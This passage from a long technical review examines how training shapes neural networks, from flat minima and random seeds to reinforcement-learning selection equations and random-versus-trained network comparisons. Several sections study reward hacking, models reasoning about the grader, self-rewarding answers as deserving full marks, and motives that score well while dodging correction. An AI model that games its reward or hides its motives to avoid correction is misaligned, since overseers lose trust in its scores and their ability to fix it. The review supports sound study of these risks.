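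Defenders of flatness have replied in two ways. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) proposes a measure that stays the same when a layer or a unit is rescaled. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports that when a network was rescaled partway through training, its sharpness jumped and then fell quickly as SGD continued. This suggests that SGD would seldom reach the rescaled settings by itself. The probability that random weights compute the same function did not change when the network was rescaled, which makes it a more robust measure than flatness.

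The dispute has since moved to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and learns the general rule only much later. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) argues that a network must reach a flat region before it can generalise, on the evidence that pushing training towards sharp solutions delays generalisation. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, instead tested the effect of pushing training towards flat solutions, using small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97 or 113. Some runs used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights. Others used weight decay, both or neither, with five seeds for each setting.

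SAM alone produced much flatter solutions, but the networks still only memorised the training data, so flatness was not enough to make them generalise. With weight decay they learned the general rule, and adding SAM to weight decay made this happen up to four times sooner, measured in passes through the data. Each SAM step takes more computation, so the reduction in computing time is smaller. Harwani also reports that sharp solutions often generalise, which is evidence that flatness is not necessary either.

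Harwani explains the result with two hand-built networks for a task in which each input is a list of d values, all 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the first two. The memorising network has one hidden unit per training example. The general network has only four, one for each combination of the first two values. For inputs of 20 values and 100 training examples, one version of the construction gives:

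| Network | Hidden units | Sum of curvatures | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 100 | 22 | 38,200 |
| General | 4 | 22 | 16 |

Flatness cannot distinguish these networks, but weight decay strongly favours the second. Harwani also proves that, for a range of weight sizes, the memorising solution is stable under gradient descent but unstable under SAM. This could explain why SAM speeds up the change only after weight decay has made the weights small enough.

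Other recent work also counts against flatness as a general guide to performance on new data. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper minima, which could coincide with better performance on new data. They argue that some functions need sharper minima, for example because they draw a tighter boundary between two classes. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that flat solutions and sharpness-aware methods can both generalise poorly even in convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys. Flatness seems to predict where SGD can settle better than it predicts what the network will do on new data.

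### Starting from a bad solution

Gradient descent in the two-weight example ended at the perfect fit nearest to its start. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, showed that deep networks can behave similarly. They first trained image classifiers on randomly labelled copies of the training images with some pixels blanked out, then continued training on the original images with the correct labels.

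Plain SGD fitted the correct labels perfectly after this pretraining, but accuracy on new images was up to 40 percentage points lower than after a random start. The researchers then added three common techniques: weight decay, data augmentation (random crops and flips of the images) and momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. For a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, the results on new images were:

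| Added to plain SGD | Accuracy from a random start | Accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The gap of almost 29 points in the top row is strong evidence that the path matters, because the network, the loss, the final training data and the optimizer were the same. Plain SGD made only the changes required to fit the correct labels. Relative to the size of the final weights, it moved 0.21 from the bad start, compared with 0.95 from a random one.

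The repairs support this view less clearly. Weight decay in effect adds a term to the loss, and data augmentation adds training examples, so both change the problem as well as the path. Momentum, however, changes only the path, and it closed nearly the whole gap by itself.

The bad start was also highly artificial. Liu and colleagues note that networks trained from different random starts tend to generalise about equally well. Starting weights might therefore matter little when they are random, but a great deal when they come from earlier training on something else. Developers of language models usually start from a model that has already had a lot of training.

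### Runs that differ only in their seed

If the path matters, a different random seed may be enough to change the solution. McCoy, Min and Linzen tested this with BERT, an early language model, in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They trained 100 copies of the same pretrained model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The training runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer.

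On new examples of the usual kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to treat a sentence as following from another whenever the other contains all its words, which wrongly makes "the lawyer visited the doctor" follow from "the doctor visited the lawyer". On pairs of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%. Most of the models had therefore learned something like the shortcut, but to very different degrees.

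The seed made a large difference on some types of sentence, but on others every run made the same mistake. When the first sentence was passive, as in "the senators were helped by the managers", no model scored above 4% at rejecting the claim that the senators helped the managers.

McCoy and colleagues think that the loss has many minima that attract BERT equally, so small accidents determine which one training reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that supports part of this. The models that relied on word overlap and those that handled sentence structure better lay in separate low-loss regions. All the runs began from the same pretrained weights, so a different ordering of the hidden units probably doesn't explain the separation. But the result is compatible with the volume view if the two regions are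 similar in size.

Differences between seeds on ordinary tests should be interpreted more cautiously, because some of them come from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. After correcting for the limited size of the test set, the paper estimated the real variation at 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. The random choice of test examples cannot explain a range as wide as 0% to 66%.

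A toy experiment from October 2026 produced much greater divergence. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, by reinforcement learning on questions that were mostly about the model itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. Zhong ran 30 seeds with each of two ways of asking for the reward. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, so the runs within each set of 30 differed only in the answers and rewards that the model happened to sample.

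All 60 trained models ended up somewhat different. Some claimed human-like feelings, one type spoke as a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Some learned to describe their own answers as complete and deserving full marks. The original model always identified itself as Qwen, but trained versions claimed identities ranging from another company's model to the "Guardian Angel of China". Zhong calls it a toy project and did not test most of the design choices. The reward also changed with the model, so an early accident could alter what later training rewarded. This feedback would be weaker with a fixed grader.

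Runs with different seeds do not always diverge so widely, even without a target persona. *What am I, if not an AI?* describes using reinforcement learning to stop two larger models from identifying themselves as language models, without specifying what they should say instead. In most runs, Mistral 7B adopted the same persona, a Catholic American woman. Llama 3.1 8B produced a wider range of personas, mostly rural, working-class Americans. The effect of the seed therefore seems to depend on the starting model.

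## The view that reinforcement learning amplifies whatever earns reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from its own rollouts, so the starting model determines the first training data. The fifth explanation, which researchers call the behavioural selection model, is that training makes behaviour more common when it occurs in high-scoring rollouts and rarer when it occurs in low-scoring ones. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, reduces this to the claim that any pattern of thought that correlates with high reward will increase during training.

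Reinforcement learning can amplify a behavior that only correlates with reward, because each update makes the whole of a high-scoring rollout more probable, including the parts that did not improve the score. Suppose a model's answers are right more often when they begin with a bulleted plan, but only because those answers also tend to check their arithmetic. Training will then make both the checking and the plans more common, even if the designers did not want plans.

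The faulty-objective view is mainly about how much reward a behaviour earns. In the selection view, it also matters how common the behaviour already is. Even a clumsy exploit can spread if the policy produces it often and it earns more than the current average reward. In the *Maco-RL* run with leaked solutions, attempts that involved copying were about five times as likely to earn a reward as attempts that didn't.

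### An equation for the spread of a behaviour

While training Beam, Reflection borrowed from population genetics to express this idea as an equation. For each task, the policy generates a group of rollouts. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a fraction π of rollouts show a behaviour, and these score g standard deviations higher on average than the rest. Rollouts with the behaviour then have an average advantage of g(1 − π), and those without it have an average advantage of −gπ.

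Each batch pushes the policy towards a type of rollout in proportion to how often that type occurs and to its average advantage. The behaviour gains π × g(1 − π), and the alternatives lose (1 − π) × gπ, which is the same amount. Adding the two gives

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

Here L is the log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)), not the loss. It is 0 when half of all rollouts show the behaviour and −4.6 when 1% do. Time t is measured in batches, and κη is a single constant for how strongly the training recipe changes the policy. A behaviour becomes more common if g is positive, becomes less common if g is negative and barely changes if g is close to zero.

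The equation implies that rare behaviours spread extremely slowly. If k = 2κηg stays constant, the share of rollouts changes at a rate of kπ²(1 − π)², and the time to get from a starting share π₀ to one half is

T = (1/k) × [1/π₀ − 1/(1 − π₀) + 2 ln((1 − π₀)/π₀)]

The table compares this with the simplest models of natural selection, in which the log-odds of an advantageous gene rise at a constant rate k.

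| Starting share | Time to reach half of rollouts | Time for a gene to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13/k | 2.2/k |
| 1% | 108/k | 4.6/k |
| 0.1% | 1,013/k | 6.9/k |
| 0.01% | 10,017/k | 9.2/k |

A favoured gene takes twice as long to reach 50% of a population if it starts at 0.01% instead of 1%, because each carrier reproduces at the same rate however few carriers there are. In reinforcement learning, the same change in starting frequency makes a rewarded behaviour take 93 times as long, because the push on its log-odds is proportional to how often the policy samples it. When a behaviour starts at 1%, almost half of the time it takes to reach 50% passes before it reaches 2%, so a misbehaviour that has hardly changed for most of a run may still take over later.

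Selection against a behaviour that loses reward weakens as the behaviour becomes rare, by the same calculation in reverse. If k is now the size of the negative constant, training takes 108/k to cut the behaviour from half of all rollouts to 1%, and a further 9,909/k to cut it to 0.01%.

Holding k constant is a simplification, because g is measured in standard deviations and so changes with the mix of rewards in a group. If the reward depended only on the behaviour and the groups were very large, g would be highest when the behaviour was rare or almost universal, and starting from 0.01% would take about 10 times as long as starting from 1%, rather than 93 times.

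### Forecasts for real training runs

The claim that rewarded behaviour becomes more common is close to a tautology. The equation adds to it only if developers can measure π and g before training and forecast the outcome. Reflection measured π and g at the start, from a few dozen groups of scored rollouts, and estimated κη from one completed run.

Its main numerical test used a companion equation for the reward itself:

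dR/dt = κησ_R

R is the average reward and σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, σ_R is zero, so there is nothing to select and R stops rising. Reflection compared this equation with a simpler forecast based on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds (this k is not the constant in the table). Selection can make the best of the sampled attempts typical, so the starting model's pass@k acts as a ceiling on what selection can achieve. Across 318 training runs, predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79 for the reward equation and 0.46 for the ceiling alone, which means the equation accounted for 62% of the variance in gains and the ceiling for 21%.

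There is less evidence for the log-odds equation. Reflection used it, with the same κη, to forecast whether training would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour under different reward functions, and reports that the forecasts were correct. The company then used such forecasts to choose filters and reward changes that would suppress unwanted habits, such as needless formatting and rigidly templated answers.

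A few dozen groups cannot reveal a behaviour that the policy almost never shows. The method can therefore predict what will happen to behaviours the model already has, but it is likely to miss a rare exploit that becomes important late in a long training run.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) had less success with forecasting. It followed Tülu 3, an openly documented family of language models, through three stages of training after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left the models with some unintended habits. Training on preferences and then reinforcement learning with checkable answers sometimes strengthened these habits and sometimes weakened them. The researchers found no clear pattern in the changes and no simple way to predict them. They thought it might help to measure the habits' advantage under the later training signals, but they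 did not do so, and the result therefore does not refute Reflection's equation. It does show that prevalence alone predicts the changes poorly. The habits also seldom disappeared, as the equation would suggest for a behaviour that selection has made rare.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

The same approach can describe a pattern of reasoning instead of a visible habit. *Physics of RL* examines when training will favour reward-seeking, which it loosely defines as habitually reasoning about how to obtain reward and acting on the result, across many environments. A model can score well without doing this. At the extreme, it could memorise a good action for every training situation and have no concept of reward.

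The post sorts every rollout into one of two types. In one, the model reasons about reward. In the other, it uses a skill specific to the task. Let p be the probability of reward-seeking, x the success rate with it and y the success rate without it. In a single environment, the average reward is

R = px + (1 − p)y

Gradient ascent on R raises the log-odds of p in proportion to p(1 − p)(x − y), which has the same form as Reflection's equation. Gradient ascent also raises the log-odds of x in proportion to px(1 − x) and those of y in proportion to (1 − p)y(1 − y), so a model improves at whichever approach it practises.

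Given these rates, the outcome depends on the skill gap and learnability. The skill gap, x − y, is how much better the model does when it reasons about reward. Learnability is how quickly each skill improves with practice. With one environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with a large advantage and the direct skill improves too slowly to catch up. It can also win without an initial advantage if its skill improves fast enough.

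A numerical example shows how hard this is for a rare pattern. Suppose that reward-seeking succeeds 60% of the time and the direct approach 30%, that both are equally easy to learn, and that only 1% of rollouts begin with reward-seeking. The direct approach then gets 99% of the practice. By the time it succeeds as often as reward-seeking, reward-seeking has risen only from 1% to about 1.01% of rollouts.

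Transfer between environments changes the result. If reasoning about the grader earns reward in one programming task, the model may also do it more often in the next. Suppose this tendency transfers completely, while the skills needed to do each task directly do not transfer at all. The push towards reward-seeking is multiplied by the number of environments, but each direct skill still improves only through practice in its own environment. In the numerical case, reward-seeking reaches half of all rollouts before the gap closes if there are at least about 130 environments, or about 1,200 if its starting share is 0.1%.

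*Physics of RL* finds the same pattern under more general assumptions. The lower the starting probability of reward-seeking, the more environments it needs, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern also held in simulations where the environments differed and similar ones shared more. It holds only if reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the direct skills do.

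The post lists several of its own assumptions as unrealistic. Real rollouts do not divide neatly into two types, since a model can think about the grader for a sentence and then solve the task in the ordinary way. Another assumption is that practicing the direct approach does not improve the reward-seeking one. If reward-seeking rollouts could draw on the direct skills, they would improve as those skills improved. According to the post, training would then probably reach reward-seeking more easily.

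A reader's comment under the post objects that the model ignores how much machinery each skill needs. If one general strategy can replace a thousand separate skills, training might favour it even if it is rare at the start, because it needs less machinery. But if reward-seeking works only with the help of the task's own skill, it adds machinery, and improving that skill would require less. Reward-seeking can also reduce reward directly. In Beam's training, the shorter of two correct solutions earned more, so a paragraph about the grader would have had to improve the result enough to make up for its length.

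A second comment is about what learnability would be in practice. Thinking about reward might help a model discover effective strategies and apply them elsewhere, but a drive specific to one kind of task might equally make the best strategy for that task easier to find. The toy model provides no evidence on which is more common. Its author proposes testing this by training small language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and measure transfer, arguing that existing large runs would be too hard to disentangle.

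### Why varied training might favour general strategies

In December 2026, Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to identify and remove the pressures behind misaligned traits, rather than suppress the traits afterwards. The team report that experiments across different training pipelines and models supported the framework.

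This view predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The toy model suggests that this is because variety slows the learning of skills specific to one environment without slowing the learning of a general strategy. If 100,000 rollouts are split evenly across 10 environments, a skill specific to one of them gets up to 10,000 rollouts of practice. If they are split across 1,000 environments, it gets at most 100. A strategy that works everywhere can gain from all 100,000 in both cases.

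The prediction is uncomfortable because adding variety to the data was also what taught the CoinRun agents to seek the coin. Variety removes shortcuts that work in only a few environments, but not strategies that work in all of them. If the grader is flawed in every environment, finding out what it rewards is one such strategy. Many general strategies are harmless, though. Another comment under *Physics of RL* gives the example of arithmetic, which transfers widely and has nothing to do with reward-seeking.

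Beam's training provides an example of transfer in a large model. Some of its tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information, and rewarded it for doing so. After training on them, the model began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, so Reflection added penalties for needless follow-ups and clarifications.

The second example concerns a skill. Reflection included no search or browsing tasks in the first 83% of its main reinforcement-learning run, yet Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between the 27% and 83% marks. If useful skills transfer this well, it is not easy to meet the toy model's condition that reward-seeking transfers at least as well.

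*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* considers training that switches between objectives, as when developers alternate reward functions or mix in supervised examples. It describes three possible outcomes: the model may learn one general strategy, recognise which environment it is in and follow a separate strategy for each, or keep replacing one strategy with another as the training changes. The outcome depends on how easily the model can tell the environments apart and how strongly training pushes it to use the same internal machinery for all of them.

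So training in a thousand environments, each with a recognisable format, might produce a collection of habits specific to each format. It seems less likely that new learning would constantly replace the old, at least for abilities. Beam spent 26% of its run on mathematics, science and competitive programming alone, and then 13% on software engineering alone. Its scores in the fields left out did not fall in either phase.

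### The effect of the starting model

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce actions that the model tries, so the starting model can affect the outcome even when the reward is the same. Geodesic's toy model isolates this effect using a policy that chooses among three actions. Each update changes an action's log-weight in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage.

Suppose actions A and B both earn a reward of 1, action C earns nothing, and the policy chooses A 20% of the time, B 10% and C 70%. The average reward is 0.3, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.7. But A's log-weight rises by 0.14 and B's by only 0.07, because the policy samples A twice as often. With a step size of 1, the ratio of A to B grows from 2 to about 2.15 in a single update. Geodesic proves that in the idealised case of exact gradients and very small steps, this ratio keeps growing for as long as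 training continues. A ends up dominant even though B earns the same reward.

Chance has a similar effect when the number of samples is finite. When Geodesic started A and B with equal probabilities, some simulated runs ended almost entirely at A and others at B, depending on which action the policy happened to draw first. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the variation between runs.

The case closest to reward hacking gives faithful work a reward of 0.8, because the model can solve 80% of the tasks honestly, and hacking a reward of 1. Suppose the policy works faithfully 10% of the time, hacks 1% of the time and otherwise fails, so the average reward is 0.09. The push towards each behaviour is its frequency multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average, which gives 0.1 × 0.71 = 0.071 for faithful work and 0.01 × 0.91 = 0.009 for hacking. Faithful work therefore grows faster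 at first, even though its reward is lower. Once it makes up 99% of rollouts and hacking the other 1%, the average reward is 0.802, slightly more than faithful work earns, and the average can then rise only if hacking becomes more common.

With exact gradients, this model always reaches the action with the highest reward eventually. A good starting point delays the hacking but doesn't prevent it. The delay may be enough, because developers stop training and the policy may get better at honest work in the meantime. But when Geodesic used finite samples, even starting points that looked safe under the exact gradient sometimes led to hacking, after the policy happened to sample it early.

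Developers can use this effect by making a rare behaviour more common before reinforcement learning begins. By the equation above, raising a behaviour's frequency from 0.01% to 1% would cut the time it needs to reach 50% by 99%. Beam rarely declined to answer a question, so Reflection first gave it a small set of examples, two-thirds of which showed the model abstaining. Reflection then chose questions on which some rollouts abstained and others gave wrong answers, because the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts with identical rewards. Confident errors became less common during training, while accuracy on questions the model could already answer stayed about the same.

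Several studies of language models have compared starting points. *PRIOR* (2026) began reinforcement learning from three versions of a model whose supervised examples contained few, more or many calls to external tools. The training recipe was the same, and all three reached similar accuracy, but they differed sharply in how often they used tools. Even after reinforcement learning, the versions trained on more calls did worse with tools than without them, so training on results had not eliminated an unhelpful habit. However, tool use was less likely to last when it was poorly matched to success on the task.

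A higher score before reinforcement learning does not guarantee a better result afterward. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites experiments by Kang and colleagues in which models with higher accuracy after supervised fine-tuning sometimes ended up weaker after identical reinforcement learning. The selection view can explain this, because a model can be accurate on average and still produce too little variety for reinforcement learning to select from.

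For skills that the reward measures, chance seems to matter less than Geodesic's simulations might suggest. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that, among problems a base model rarely solved, separate reinforcement-learning runs largely improved on the same ones. In two comparisons, with five and eight independent runs, the runs agreed closely enough that an ideal predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.9 with the gains. Part of this agreement came from measuring every gain against the same estimate of the starting score. With separate estimates, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84.

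The difference makes sense if training runs converge on behaviors that affect the reward but vary in those that don't. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tests part of this by following traits such as flattery, refusal and power-seeking through training on unrelated tasks. Supervised fine-tuning changed some of these traits, whereas reinforcement learning with checkable answers largely preserved them. Reflection's equation predicts this for traits with a g near zero. But the traits may also have survived partly because the policy stayed close to its starting point. When supervised fine-tuning included a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs, its effects became more like those of reinforcement learning.

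The two mathematical models also make different predictions about such traits. In Reflection's equation, a trait that makes no difference to reward stays at its original frequency. In Geodesic's model, the more common of two equally good solutions grows at the expense of the other, and so does any trait that goes with it. The predictions differ because Reflection assumes training can adjust a trait separately from success at the task, while Geodesic gives each combination of the two its own weight. The behavior of a real network probably lies somewhere between these predictions and varies from one trait to another.

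### Equal behaviour from different motives

The most important trait that doesn't affect reward may be a model's reason for doing its task. Geodesic simulated a policy with three patterns of thought: ineffective, aligned and misaligned. The aligned and misaligned patterns succeeded equally often in training, but only the aligned one kept doing the task out of distribution. Geodesic ran the simulation from several starting mixtures of the three patterns. The training results were identical each time because the graded behaviour was the same, but only the run that began with more aligned than misaligned thinking performed well out of distribution.

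*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that reinforcement learning's tendency to amplify whatever earns reward is both a risk and an opportunity. The post uses "motivations" to mean high-level features inside a model that influence its behaviour across many situations, not felt desires. Banning a high-reward action lowers the policy's reward, so training pushes against the ban. Changing the motive behind an action need not lower reward, so training may push less against that change. Developers could influence motives by, for instance, using prompts that present an exploit as permitted or discarding rollouts with undesirable reasoning.

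As support, the post cites a case in which prompts used during reinforcement learning changed how a model generalised without changing its behaviour in training. In another case, training on correct results still increased reward hacking when the model had considered exploits in its reasoning. The post calls such findings suggestive because none separates the effect of motives from the effect of actions. It also treats as serious the objection that a motive is only an interpretation people place on a pattern of actions.

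Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, concludes from the same framework that developers should ask whether a change to training affects which motives a model acts on or only how it acts on them. Puria adds that the effects of attempts to influence motives are currently hard to predict.

Selection could favour motives other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model might aim at anything that reliably accompanies being selected. A model that wanted to influence the deployed system's behaviour would also try to score well during training, because training discards policies that score badly. If developers offered a high reward for openly misbehaving, a reward-seeker would accept, while an influence-seeker would refuse in order to avoid being corrected. Redwood Research sees no special reason to think reward-seeking is the most likely of these motives, and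 considers it far from certain that any of them will arise.

The selection view alone cannot predict which of these motives training will favour, because they earn the same reward. The prediction also depends on how common each motive was at the start, which in turn depends on pretraining, how easily a network can represent the motive, and what the policy happened to try first. Reflection could measure the prevalence of templates and needless formatting because a grader can recognise them in the text. If a motive leaves no trace in the training rollouts, neither π nor g can be measured from the outside, so forecasting it would require identifying the motive inside the network.

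## Network or optimizer: experiments that separate the two

The volume view and the path view make different predictions about untrained networks. Suppose researchers draw parameters at random and keep only the settings that get every training example right. The resulting networks should behave like networks trained by SGD if volume determines what training finds, and differently if the optimizer's path does.

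Scherlis and Belrose distinguish a strict version of the volume view from a weaker one. In the strict version, SGD reaches every parameter setting exactly as often as Bayesian learning would, which they think is probably false for real networks. In the weaker version, the chance of ending in each low-loss region only has to match the region's volume, and the optimizer may determine where in the region training stops.

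### What the test can detect

In the two-weight network, the test sometimes does not distinguish the two views. Suppose researchers draw both weights from a standard normal distribution and keep only the draws that satisfy w₁ + 10w₂ = 1. The remaining draws are spread along the line of perfect fits, centred on the point nearest zero. On the input (1, −10), where the intended solution outputs 1, 31% of them give a positive output.

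Gradient descent gives the same 31% if its starting weights come from the same distribution. It moves each starting point to the nearest point on the line without changing where it sits along the line, so the end points have exactly the same distribution as the random draws. Sign descent, which moves both weights by equal amounts, gives a positive output in 38% of runs. Gradient descent from weights very close to zero almost never gives one. The comparison therefore depends on the update rule and the scale of the starting weights.

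### Comparing the probabilities of individual functions

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two methods function by function. They defined a function by the labels a network gives to a fixed set of test examples, usually 100 images in two classes. With 100 images, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions for networks that fit the training set S perfectly.

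For each function f, they estimated two probabilities. P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that SGD ends at f if training stops as soon as the network makes no errors on S. They measured it by training between 10,000 and a million networks and counting the results. P_B(f|S) is the probability that random parameters compute f, given that they fit S. For functions that fit S, Bayes' rule gives

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

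where P(f) is the volume of f and P(S) is the total volume of all the functions that fit. Since P(S) is the same for every function, only volume makes one more probable than another.

The training sets had up to 45,000 examples, so drawing networks at random would never produce one that fit. Mingard and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches randomly drawn networks in the limit of infinite width. They could sample from it directly with a squared-error loss, but the loss that most classifiers use required a further approximation.

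The experiments covered fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a network that reads text in sequence. The tasks were to tell odd digits from even ones, sort clothing into two groups, classify film reviews as positive or negative, and classify measurements of the ionosphere. The clearest result came from a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 10,000 digits, with a million samples each from SGD and Bayesian sampling. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two estimates of each function's probability usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. The estimates were also clearly correlated for the other networks and tasks, though sometimes less closely.

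The agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ functions makes it look. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent. If so, two methods whose chances of error match on each of the 100 test images will also give similar probabilities to all the functions.

The optimizer still had measurable effects. With Adam, the average error rose from 1.13% for batches of 32 to 2.67% for batches of 512, and quadrupling the step size for the larger batches reduced their error to 2.14%. With a squared-error loss, larger batches lowered the error instead. Adam and Adagrad led to similar distributions of functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. An idealised form of gradient descent, with an infinitely wide network and infinitesimal steps, missed functions that made up about a third of SGD's results.

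Bayesian sampling and the optimizer agreed much less when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. The average error was 5.80% for the Bayesian samples and 13.4% for the trained networks. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the optimizer's. The researchers attribute this to a weaker bias, because corrupted labels make the volumes of the competing functions less unequal, so other influences can matter more. By the same reasoning, the optimizer should matter little if an unintended solution has vastly more volume than the intended one, but it could decide the outcome if their volumes are similar.

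### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, avoided the infinite-width approximation by sampling finite networks at random. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 parameters, to distinguish two classes of digits or photographs. Their "guess and check" method drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept the network if it classified all the training images correctly. The training sets had only 2 to 32 images because the number of draws needed rises so fast with each added image. A network that labelled images at random would get all 32 right about once in 4.3 billion draws.

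LeNet can fit such a training set and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, yet the random networks that fit it did about as well as trained ones. This was true only when comparing networks with similar losses, after adjusting for the size of their weights. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most of the random networks had higher losses. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the result holds with a different loss function but not with an architecture designed to lack the usual bias. This supports the volume view's claim that the network's design matters, whatever SGD adds.

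Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. Weights between −1 and 1 produce large outputs, so once the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss and its gradient become tiny and training practically stops. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and random networks averaged 82.8%. With a standard scale for the starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The random networks did not improve, because rescaling a layer of this type of network doesn't change its classifications.

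Peleg and Hein also ran SGD on random networks that already fitted every training image, and doing so improved almost all of them. So in this setting, the solutions SGD finds take up only a small part of the volume of perfect fits.

They then varied the size of the networks. Trained networks did better as they became wider, but width barely changed the accuracy of random networks or the chance that a random draw fitted the data. Adding layers made random networks worse and left trained ones unchanged or worse. Peleg and Hein conclude that width helps because the optimizer finds solutions with a wider margin between the two classes, and that depth hurts because of the network itself. The pattern was similar for LeNet, fully connected networks and a small ResNet, but only on two-class tasks with at most 32 training images. They do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

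### Proofs about width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that random networks can do worse than trained ones. The networks' task is to recover a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. In the experiments, the table had 25 entries and the network was given 15 sums, so infinitely many tables fitted. The true table had rank one, meaning that its rows were all multiples of a single row. Each network is a product of matrices, one for each layer, with an optional nonlinear function between them.

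Their first theorem shows that as the layers become wider, random networks that fit the sums end up recovering the rest of the table no better than random networks chosen without looking at the data. Each entry of the table adds up contributions from many random weights, so in a very wide network the entries behave like independent normal variables. Knowing 15 of the sums then gives no information about the 10 directions they leave undetermined. With normally distributed weights, the difference from chance is at most of order 1/√k for width k. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the table in a two-layer linear network, with a probability that approaches 1 as width grows.

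Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to a matrix of rank one, so deep random networks tend to produce tables close to rank one before any training. This bias helps when the true table has low rank. For linear networks and a true table of rank one, Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of a poor recovery falls in proportion to 1/d for depth d. The same bias could hurt on a task where the true table has high rank.

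The width theorem covers nonlinear functions that are symmetric about the origin, such as tanh, but not ReLU. It also holds constant how closely a network must fit the sums, and Alexander and colleagues note that a stricter requirement at each width might restore good results. Their experiments used five-by-five tables and eight seeds. The gradient descent runs also started from much smaller weights than the random draws typically had, so the difference in results may come partly from the scale of the weights, as in the two-weight example.

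### Larger training sets

Some studies have found that random networks do better than trained ones. *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026) found that, in networks with up to a million parameters, the solutions occupying the most volume at low training loss generally outperformed those that SGD reached. The advantage was larger in narrower networks. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggested that this result conflicted with Peleg and Hein's because it came from larger training sets, and they tested training set sizes between the two.

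They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, to estimate how many networks with weights of 1 or −1 have each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate, g, of the number of networks with each combination. It accepts a move from a combination with estimate g to one with estimate g′ with probability min(1, g/g′). After each step, it raises the estimate for the current combination. This makes common combinations harder to re-enter and pushes the search towards rare ones. Once the search visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true numbers.

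Pakman and colleagues applied this to three networks with between 75,958 and 151,862 weights, which sorted digits or items of clothing into ten classes. For the smallest network, the accuracy on new images was:

| Data | Training images | Typical random network | Full-batch descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
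| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Random networks gained more from extra data than trained ones did. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer is essential when data are scarce and the network's own bias matters more as data increase.

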